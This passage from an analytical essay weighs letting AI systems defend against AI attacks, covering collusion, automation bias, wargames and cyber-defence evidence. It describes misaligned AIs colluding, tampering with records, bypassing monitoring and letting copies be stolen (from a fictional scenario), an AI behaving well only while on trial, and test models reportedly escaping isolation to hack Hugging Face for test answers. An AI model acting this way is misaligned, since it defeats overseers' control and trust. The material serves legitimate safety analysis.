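The attack itself may change *m*. Suppose people thought the defender had a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and then learn that the attacker is a rogue AI whose developers trained it in much the same way. Assume that such an attack has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the defender is misaligned and a 10 per cent chance if it is loyal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

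*m* = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

The risk with delegation is now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, which is higher than the 0.5 of a human-speed defence, so people should no longer delegate. This is correlated failure, in which the attacking and defending systems go wrong for a shared reason, and it can happen even if the two never communicate.

Correlated failure matters even if people choose their defence long before any attack. If they expect the attacker to be a rogue AI related to the defender, they should already use 0.6 in their calculation. The 20 per cent applies on ordinary days, when they don't need the defender. They may also have no chance to reconsider later, because a defence that runs at machine speed could finish before anyone has identified the attacker.

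Some attacks are much weaker evidence about other AI systems. If a criminal tells an obedient AI to rob a bank, that hardly suggests that other systems disobey their users. The figure for a defender with a very different training history would also stay closer to the original 20 per cent. A severe attack may raise *H* at the same time. If people would lose 70 per cent of the time on their own, delegating and losing 64 per cent of the time is still slightly better.

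AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario about an AI race, includes a similar discovery. The American government shuts down an AI called Agent-4 because it is probably misaligned. Tests then indicate that its predecessor, Agent-3, may be misaligned too, and the President transfers most of the developer's computing power to a rival company whose model looks more trustworthy. The government can do this because it has another model available and several weeks to test it. A defender in the middle of a cyberattack might have no other model to switch to and no time to test one.

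### Collusion between the two sides' systems

In the same scenario, rival AI systems make a deal without people on either side knowing. Agent-4 expects its American developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, bypasses its developer's monitoring and talks to the copy. The two then merge into a joint system so that neither can betray the other.

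Two AIs with incompatible aims can still collude like this, because both may prefer a share of control to the risk that people will switch them off. But each must trust the other to keep its promise, and either might do better by exposing the other to the people in charge.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can use this weakness. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that make collusion harder. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an AI defender under attack, a case he does not discuss.

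| Condition | Collusion is harder if | An AI defender under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many would have to take part | Two may be enough |
| Defectors | One defector ruins the plan | A separate monitor could expose the deal |
| Similarity | Histories and objectives differ | Tasks are opposed, but training may be similar |
| Communication | Information flows through few channels | The defender has to examine what the attacker sends |
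| Repetition | Each decision stands alone | The two may meet many times |
| Shared knowledge | Systems know little about each other's situation | Each may be able to guess what the other is |

Drexler's own design does better on most of these points. Several AI systems propose plans, and other systems compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out step by step, and further systems monitor the results. A deceptive plan would succeed only if no critic reported it. Drexler concludes that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they don't trust individually. He claims only that engineers can build such an arrangement, so examples of collusion among carelessly designed systems don't refute him.

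If the systems are much cleverer than their designers, they may still find a way to cooperate that nobody anticipated. Telling them they are being monitored seems to be a weak deterrent, since it generally reduced collusion between AI agents only marginally in the tests reported in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026).

Drexler's design is also too slow for a defender that must react within a second, because a person has to choose between plans. It suits campaign and policy decisions. For split-second decisions, people could use the design in advance to test the defender's rules, and they could run a monitor from a different developer alongside the defender.

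### Agreements that leaders do not understand

The coordination reply also works only if leaders know what they are agreeing to. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival AI to evaluate each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Agent-4 has already tampered with its records, and it draws attention to its rival's most suspicious behaviour, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. Chinese experts then ask their own AI to interpret the published findings, but by this time it is Agent-4's partner and encourages them to doubt the evidence. Two governments that depended on such advice could negotiate in good faith and still sign an agreement that mainly benefited the AIs advising them.

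But leaders have never understood every detail of the treaties they sign. They rely on advisers with different interests to point out the traps, and Drexler's competing critics could do the same. People can also act on suspicion. Even in the scenario, the President orders Agent-4's shutdown on the basis of the ambiguous results. People can do this only while they control the off switch, and the shutdown comes too late to recover the copy that has already left the country.

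### The power to refuse orders

People can refuse orders, a safeguard that AI forces may lack. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to clear the streets and officers to pass on the order. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. An AI force that always obeys its commander removes this obstacle, so Herd's worry about vicious owners applies within a country as well as between countries. The decision model also leaves out this danger, because it counts a defender as safe if it is loyal to its owner, even if the owner uses it against everyone else.

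Designers could try to make AI systems refuse unlawful orders. They might do so more reliably than soldiers, who have carried out many such orders. But an AI that can overrule its commander is harder to correct, and a misaligned one could use the law as an excuse to disobey. A compromise would let the AI decline an order but not act against the person who gave it. This limits the damage from a mistaken refusal, but refusing an order to defend a city could still do great harm.

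Refusal matters most when the order is to use force against people. Few soldiers or analysts would have a moral reason to refuse to shoot down an incoming missile or block a stolen password, so automating those actions does little to weaken refusal as a safeguard. Delegating the control of crowds or borders weakens it much more, even if the government gains the same speed.

### Dependence on a few developers

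Cotra argues that people may need AI to protect themselves from AI. If only a few companies can supply this defensive AI, a single flaw could disable the defences of many countries at once. Governments might also hesitate to regulate a company, or to shut down its system, while their own security depended on it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. If those parties also used differently trained systems, correlated failure would be less likely and collusion would be harder. But Herd's prisoner's dilemma becomes more dangerous with every additional owner who could strike first.

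One way to ease this conflict is for small countries to rent defensive AI from a supplier that watches for misuse and can cut off the service. More countries would then have a defence, without each getting a system it could modify as it likes. But they would depend on the supplier, which could withdraw its protection in the middle of a dispute.

### AI as an aid to agreement

AI could also make human coordination faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building tools early for deal-making and collective decisions, so that people already use them widely when AI progress speeds up. A negotiating tool might search thousands of possible treaty terms for a set that both sides prefer to no treaty. Other tools could look for loopholes before anyone signs.

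Carlsmith helps identify where this would work. Both sides in an arms race would often prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a shared reason to make a deal, and better technology might help them make credible commitments. Agreement is impossible with an opponent that wants the race itself, such as the "locust-like" agents Carlsmith imagines, which want only to consume resources as fast as possible and would have no reason to accept an offer to slow down. A misaligned AI that needs resources for some other purpose might accept a bargain, but people would still have to make sure it kept its side.

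AI may help most with the verification problem Scharre raised. In principle, two rivals could jointly build an AI inspector that examined each side's military software and reported only whether a person had to approve a launch. They could then erase the inspector and everything it had seen. Both sides would have to trust it, but they could spend months testing it, and it would need no weapons. A country could still cheat by showing the inspector a false copy of its software.

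Neither kind of tool requires people to delegate their defence. Negotiators who start before an attack can spend weeks on a draft that AI helped them write, and can ask AI systems from several developers to criticise it.

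## Experiments on people and models making fast decisions

Researchers have tested versions of two assumptions behind the argument so far: that a person who approves a machine's decisions can catch its mistakes, and that people who delegate their defence find it harder to act together. They have also put AI systems in charge of simulated crises. None of these studies tests a human-speed defence against an AI attacker that causes real losses, so each covers only part of the dilemma.

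### Whether a supervisor catches mistakes

A supervisor can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make a person doubt it, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when the person would do better to follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with either 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst,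 whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right.

Respondents changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, people with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and people with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

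Switching can be reasonable, though. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser that has had "extensive testing and training".

Trained people may do better. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, counting those with correct advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The estimates for trials with wrong advice only are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for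 differences such as age and skill.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A commander would want a supervisor to make that distinction. But the cadets were already better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took part three years later. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but the number of trials they counted suggests that this includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

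Expertise protects people only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
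|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers chose the errors themselves, so the table doesn't show how often a real product would mislead doctors, but it does show that even very experienced readers got most of the misleading cases wrong. A misaligned AI defender could win trust in the same way, by working well until people stopped checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same is true of AI defence, people will become worse at checking an AI defender as it gets better.

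### Whether the person improves the result

A supervisor who makes some mistakes might still improve decisions overall. To find out, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average score was half a standard deviation higher.

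People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Two tasks from the same experiment show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

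This research mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). Only 171 comparisons support the second figure, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

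If an AI defender is better than its operators at recognising attacks, having a person approve each action could therefore make the defence slower and less accurate. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a security team might do better by letting software block logins and handling the wider response itself than by having a person review every block.

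However, these experiments measured average performance with AI that made honest mistakes. People may want a human supervisor mainly to stop a rare disaster or an AI that hides its aims. An average over hundreds of hotel reviews is weak evidence of how well a person would do that.

### What time pressure changes

Many of these experiments set no time limit, but Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) varied the time in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, and displayed each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After answering, people saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own. The researchers had told them, correctly, that the system was right in 92.3 per cent of trials.

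People changed their decision in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds, and in 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. The system raised their average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still far below what they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44 per cent in the two-second condition and 31 per cent in the ten-second condition. But the system made only two errors in each condition, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't settle whether hurried people accept more of a machine's mistakes.

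It does show how hard it is to improve on an accurate machine. The system made 12 correct decisions for every error. Let *c* be the share of errors that a supervisor catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overturns. Supervision raises accuracy only if

*c* > 12*w*.

A person who caught every error would still lower accuracy if they overturned more than one in 12 correct decisions. The participants' final accuracy was 78.9 per cent, so they must have overturned between 15 and 23 per cent of the correct decisions.

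If letting a machine's error through does *k* times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, supervision is worthwhile when *kc* > 12*w*. A supervisor who catches half the errors and overturns a fifth of the correct decisions is therefore worth having if *k* is above 4.8. For a decision to launch missiles, *k* is probably enormous, because a mistaken launch could start a war, while a country with survivable forces can still retaliate after a mistaken delay. For a suspicious login, *k* may be below 1, because wrongly blocking it annoys one employee, while wrongly overruling a block lets an intruder in. This is a reason to keep people in the loop for policy decisions and take them out for many reflex decisions, even if speed were not a problem.

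In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, once alone and once with an AI's estimate, two weeks apart. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' average performance, but in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates an expert replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. (A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of the 25 per cent threshold for a DNA test.) The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

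Researchers measure the pull of such advice as

*weight of advice* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the AI suggests 40 and the pathologist settles on 30, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI, which gives a weight of 0.5. Using a statistical model based on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and that its influence grew under time pressure. The study had 28 people and a single task, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Some experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI.

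Other studies suggest otherwise. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people did not depend more on an automated aid when they had less time to search X-ray images. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which examines AI support in emergency medicine, cites research in which people were more likely to accept AI advice when they had more time to decide. It also cites an experiment in which, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before deciding for themselves answered faster, with similar accuracy. Time pressure sometimes makes people rely more on machines, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

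All these participants knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. Researchers can raise the stakes a little, but they can't ethically risk lives. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), higher stakes made no significant difference to two measures of how well people relied on AI. There was a trend, though, for people with more at stake to defer more often to wrong advice.

A supervisor can also have enough time but no useful choice. Participants in *Don't blame me* (2026) watched videos of drone flights and had up to seven seconds to select one of six actions or reject them all. In some conditions, the software greyed out some of the actions. In the last trial, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers set up this situation to study responsibility, but a company could create it by accident if its software ruled out the only good option before asking a person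 to approve one.

### Whether people who delegate still cooperate

The coordination reply depends on people making sacrifices for a common defence. Researchers study this with the collective-risk game, in which a group must pay to avert a shared loss. For example, four people have £10 each and must together pay £20 into a fund. If they fall short, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing the money they kept.

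If everyone pays £5, everyone keeps £5. If nobody pays, each person keeps £1 on average. Someone who pays £5 while the others pay nothing keeps only 50p on average. A player should therefore pay if the others will, and keep the money if they won't. States face a similar problem when they want to keep people in the loop but suspect a rival won't. The experiments run over several rounds, so a player who sees others paying little may stop paying too.

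Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, had some participants delegate their moves to artificial agents. Groups of these agents cooperated more, and reached the target more often, than groups of people who played for themselves. They suggest that delegating helps because it commits people in advance. Once an agent is playing, its owner can't give in to temptation or stop contributing because someone else has contributed too little. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

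Committing to a plan is a disadvantage if the plan contains a mistake. In a mathematical model, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that a group does better with agents that carry out a slightly flawed plan perfectly than with people who make mistakes during the game (*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, 2024). However, in an experiment reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), people who delegated paid more into the fund but did not reach the target more often. Some groups narrowly missed it because of small errors in their agents' instructions, which nobody could correct during the game.

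People can't override an automated defence, which is both its strength and its weakness. If two navies program their ships to hold fire unless something hits them, a nervous captain on either side cannot fire first. But if the program misreads a collision as an attack, the captain can't correct the mistake.

The commitment must also be visible to reassure anyone, and people may react badly to it. In the games described in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. When they could not tell who was deciding, their payoffs were about the same as with a known human partner, at 0.71 against 0.69 on the researchers' index. Participants who could delegate in secret did so for about 41 per cent of their decisions. A government that openly delegates its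 defence might therefore get less cooperation from its neighbours, but it cannot use the commitment to reassure them if it hides the delegation.

### Delegation and dishonesty

In other experiments, delegation made people more dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. In one, participants received more money for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the result themselves, while others had a machine report it for them. The second group could give the machine explicit rules, train it on examples, or set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

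People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine examples or goals, which let them avoid telling it exactly what to do. For example, a person who set the goal to "profit" didn't have to write an instruction to change a one to a six.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with language models that received instructions in ordinary language. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Forbidding the specific form of cheating made the models cheat less, but usually didn't stop them entirely. These results support the worry that AI forces would remove the safeguard of soldiers who refuse orders, although refusing to lie about a die roll is very different from refusing to fire on a crowd. Developers can also train later models to refuse more often.

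The two lines of research differ in who loses money from selfish behaviour. In the collective-risk game, a player who pays too little may lose everything along with the group. Cooperating is in the player's own interest as long as the others cooperate too, and an agent that sticks to its plan makes cooperation easier. In the die-roll task, the participant keeps the profit from cheating and the researchers pay for it, so sticking to a plan does not align their interests.

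The instructions also differ. The agents in the collective-risk game followed a definite plan for how much to pay, whereas cheating increased when people could give a machine a vague goal. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters more. But Köbis and colleagues compared rules with goals in the same task, so their evidence on vagueness is fairly strong.

For defence, this suggests that people should delegate with specific rules where they can. A minister who approves the rule "shoot down missiles heading for a city" knows what the machine will do, but a minister who tells an AI to "protect the country at all costs" may get harsher measures than any official would have put in writing. However, attackers can learn a specific rule and avoid triggering it, which is one reason to give an AI a broader goal.

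### Wargames with human players

Wargames let researchers study larger decisions, such as whether to escalate a conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes a game in which human players commanded forces with AI and autonomous weapons in a fictional conflict in East Asia. The players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. The speed of the systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

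Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. For instance, if a fleet slows down and turns away from a disputed island, a human commander may recognise an offer to talk, while software may record only a change of course.

This was a single game, with no comparison group playing the same crisis at human speed. It shows one way fast machines can cause escalation, but not how likely this is. Wong and colleagues recommend games with more scenarios.

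*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial in early 2023. Players were uncertain how far a rival great power had integrated AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

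The two results are compatible, because the RAND players had to deal with the consequences of fast machines' actions, while CSIS varied the characteristics of the rival its players faced. The CSIS result is mild evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's AI is enough to make leaders abandon ordinary statecraft. It doesn't show that they could still practise statecraft once machines were exchanging fire.

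RAND has since run exercises that come closer to a contest with AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. The last two require work before an attack. Such an exercise shows what its participants think they would need, but it can't test whether their plan would work against a real AI attacker.

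### Language models in command

In other simulations, AI systems make the decisions themselves. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the governments of fictional countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. These models are now old. The study also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more restrained.

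Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year, in a paper on behavioural differences between expert humans and language models in wargames. National security experts and then language models played through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and how it was instructed. When the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another too easily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas real advisers with such different views would have argued and might have noticed a mistake.

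More recent models reason much better, but this has not made them reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), leading language models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model chose an action from a numbered escalation ladder, where concessions had negative values. Nuclear signalling began at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, and full strategic nuclear war was at 1,000.

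All the models made nuclear signals and were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons. They differed greatly in how far they would escalate, and strategic nuclear war was rare. In 21 matches, no losing model chose even a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

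This matters for the coordination reply because bargaining usually requires both sides to give something up. If leaders delegated a whole campaign to a model like these, it might keep fighting when a small concession would end the crisis. Leaders could reserve all decisions about offers and concessions for themselves, but they would need enough time to make one before the machines escalated further.

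A simulated crisis is also a poor guide to what a model would do with real weapons. The models may treat the exercise as a game or a story, in which using a nuclear weapon harms no one and adds drama. Twenty-one matches is a small sample, and a small change in the scenario's wording might change the results. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and run games many times under controlled conditions before drawing conclusions.

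Researchers have begun to test a wider range of decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. The wider range is useful because a model that is too ready to fight in a crisis might still be a good adviser on a treaty.

A more direct test of the dilemma would have three teams defend identical computer networks against the same AI attacker. One team would approve every action its AI defender took, another would watch and veto, and the third would let its AI act alone. Each team would pay for its losses, and in some rounds the organisers would secretly give the teams a disloyal AI defender. This would measure how much a team loses by being slow and how much it loses by trusting a disloyal AI. Existing studies provide almost no evidence on either.

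## Cyber defence in 2025 and 2026

Computer security is the closest real-world equivalent of this test. Companies defend live networks against intruders who have begun to use AI, they bear their own losses, and some already let software act without a person's approval. The evidence is untidy because nobody controls the conditions, but it includes measured times and a detailed record of what people and machines each did in one breach in July 2026.

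### How fast intruders move

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time from compromising a first computer to reaching another or gaining higher privileges. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against such intruders, put the average for criminals at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. According to TechRadar, the average was 65 per cent faster than the year before, which would put the 2024 average at about 48 minutes.

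In the worked example of a company defending its backups, people needed 40 minutes to respond, or 26 if software did the triage. The average criminal of 2025 would have reached a second computer before the all-human defence finished, but not before the software-assisted one did. Nobody can give a considered approval in 27 seconds. However, after reaching a second computer, an intruder usually still has to find something worth stealing or destroying, so the deadline for preventing lasting harm tends to be later.

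Defenders also race to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time from disclosure to first exploitation fell to a month in 2025, then to a week and then a day in 2026. In 2024, a company that installed updates once a month could still, on average, beat the first attacker, but by 2026 it no longer could. Most companies have somewhat longer than this average, because the tracker measures only the time until the first victim anywhere is hit.

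Some attacks are faster than the average. Joe Slowik of the security company Dataminr told a London conference in June 2026 that attackers had used a flaw called React2Shell within hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he added that a team without AI might have needed days just to write a report on how to respond.

### What AI can do on a simulated network

These figures don't show how much of the attackers' speed comes from AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more directly what AI systems can do without human help. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared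 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

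AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in an expert's working time, that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, succeeding so often on the longest tasks that AISI could hardly measure their limits.

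But the simulated networks were easy targets. The model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders or defensive software. It also wasn't penalised for setting off alerts, so an attack that a real company would have noticed and stopped at the second step could still get full marks. The tests show that AI can carry out a long attack alone, but not whether it would beat a defended network. AISI also didn't report how many minutes the attacks took, which a defender would need to know. It plans to add monitoring and real-time response to later simulations.

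### What defenders say and do

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, several executives said people were already too slow. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* quotes Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, who said that for many defensive processes a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack." Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, thought the number of decisions was also a problem. She said her profession already relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour.

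DeSouza runs a business that sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this view. PayPal's experience is more informative because the company has acted. Its security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said it had removed human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases" so that it could respond at the speed of AI.

Others were holding back. David Boda, the security chief of Nationwide, a British building society, said he would not let an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) lead his defence today. But he considered it his job to make this possible in case organised criminals started using agents. Like the cautious state in the earlier delegation game, he would delegate if he expected his opponents to. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, a software security company, thought many organisations were not ready to let AI control their security, which is too immature for them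 even to expand their staff.

Randall Degges of Snyk, which also sells security software, described how a company might decide when to remove the person. The company records every decision its AI makes and asks a human reviewer whether they would have made the same one. As agreement approaches 100 per cent, engineers become comfortable removing the reviewer.

This procedure is better than guessing, but it can mislead. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a week and the reviewer agrees with 99.9 per cent of them, the reviewer still disagrees with ten, and those ten might include the only serious attack. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may also agree too readily, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. A misaligned AI could also behave perfectly throughout the trial, when a good record would benefit it most.

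Slowik's position shows that people who sound opposed can want much the same thing. He called human-only defence "doomed to fail", but expected humans to keep making the decisions, with AI gathering the information they need. He wants to speed up the steps around human approval, whereas PayPal has removed that approval in some cases.

### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017. His September 2026 MalwareTech essay, *Machine Speed is a lie*, argues that attackers have moved at machine speed for decades and that defenders don't need AI to stop them.

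Worms are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one within ten minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 100,000 in about two and a half minutes. That was too fast for any committee to respond in time, even though no AI was involved.

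People still carry out part of the most damaging attacks by hand. After an automated campaign gives a ransomware gang its first foothold, human operators usually move through the network themselves. Hutchins believes an ordinary script could do most of this, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed so often. He also points out that the breakout times CrowdStrike reports were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and says the company offers little evidence that AI explains the later decline.

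He also thinks language models are slow compared with ordinary programs, and he estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess attack data as long as his essay. A defending AI has a harder job than an attacking one. The attacker only has to learn whether each step worked, while the defender must work out where the intruder is and what they have taken, without shutting down services people need.

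The most important part of Hutchins's argument is that a company can detect an attack quickly and still respond too slowly. In many companies, the security team can declare an incident but has to ask other departments to approve and carry out the repairs, which can take days. If an intruder spreads to other computers in 29 minutes and repairs take 30, the company is too late to stop the spread even if its AI recognises the attack in a millisecond. Hutchins would rather have ordinary software cut off a suspicious computer automatically, and keep valuable passwords where an intruder can't reach them.

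A worm is fast because it repeats one fixed attack, so defenders can stop every copy by fixing the flaw it uses. An AI agent can look for another way in. The slowness of language models matters less than Hutchins suggests, because an agent can write an ordinary program to do the fast work, and an attacker can run many agents at once. For the parts of an attack that people now do by hand, a model's speed should be compared with that of a person typing.

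His figures for AI attackers were also out of date when he published them. He calculates that Mythos Preview would cost $8,000 to $42,000 per successful attack, based on its 3 successes in 10 attempts. With the 6 successes that AISI had reported in May, and the same price per attempt, the cost falls to about $4,000 to $21,000. The cost had therefore halved within weeks, though it may still be more than a criminal would pay for human help.

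Hutchins accepts that the situation could change, and says he would be the first to raise the alarm. Some relevant cases already existed when he wrote. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, in which an AI agent seems to have run every step after the initial entry. The agent reached a company's database and copied its contents in under an hour. Sophos, another security company, found an attacker using a dozen agents to test ways of evading security software. They produced nearly 80 testing modules in days instead of weeks.

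These cases show that some attackers have begun to automate the work Hutchins says people still do by hand. They are weaker evidence that AI speeds up individual attacks. An hour from entry to theft is quick, but Hutchins cites a 2025 CrowdStrike finding of data leaving a network within four minutes. Sophos agrees with him that the same signals reveal both human and AI intruders, which supports his advice to do the basics well.

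### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented AI-run intrusion happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards and meant to keep the models in an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

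OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives precise times for much of what happened. The table combines these with Hugging Face's account. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders did | Who acted for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights on an internal OpenAI software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Machine detected, people decided |
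| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After another alert, staff found the intrusion and took the service offline | Machine detected, people contained |
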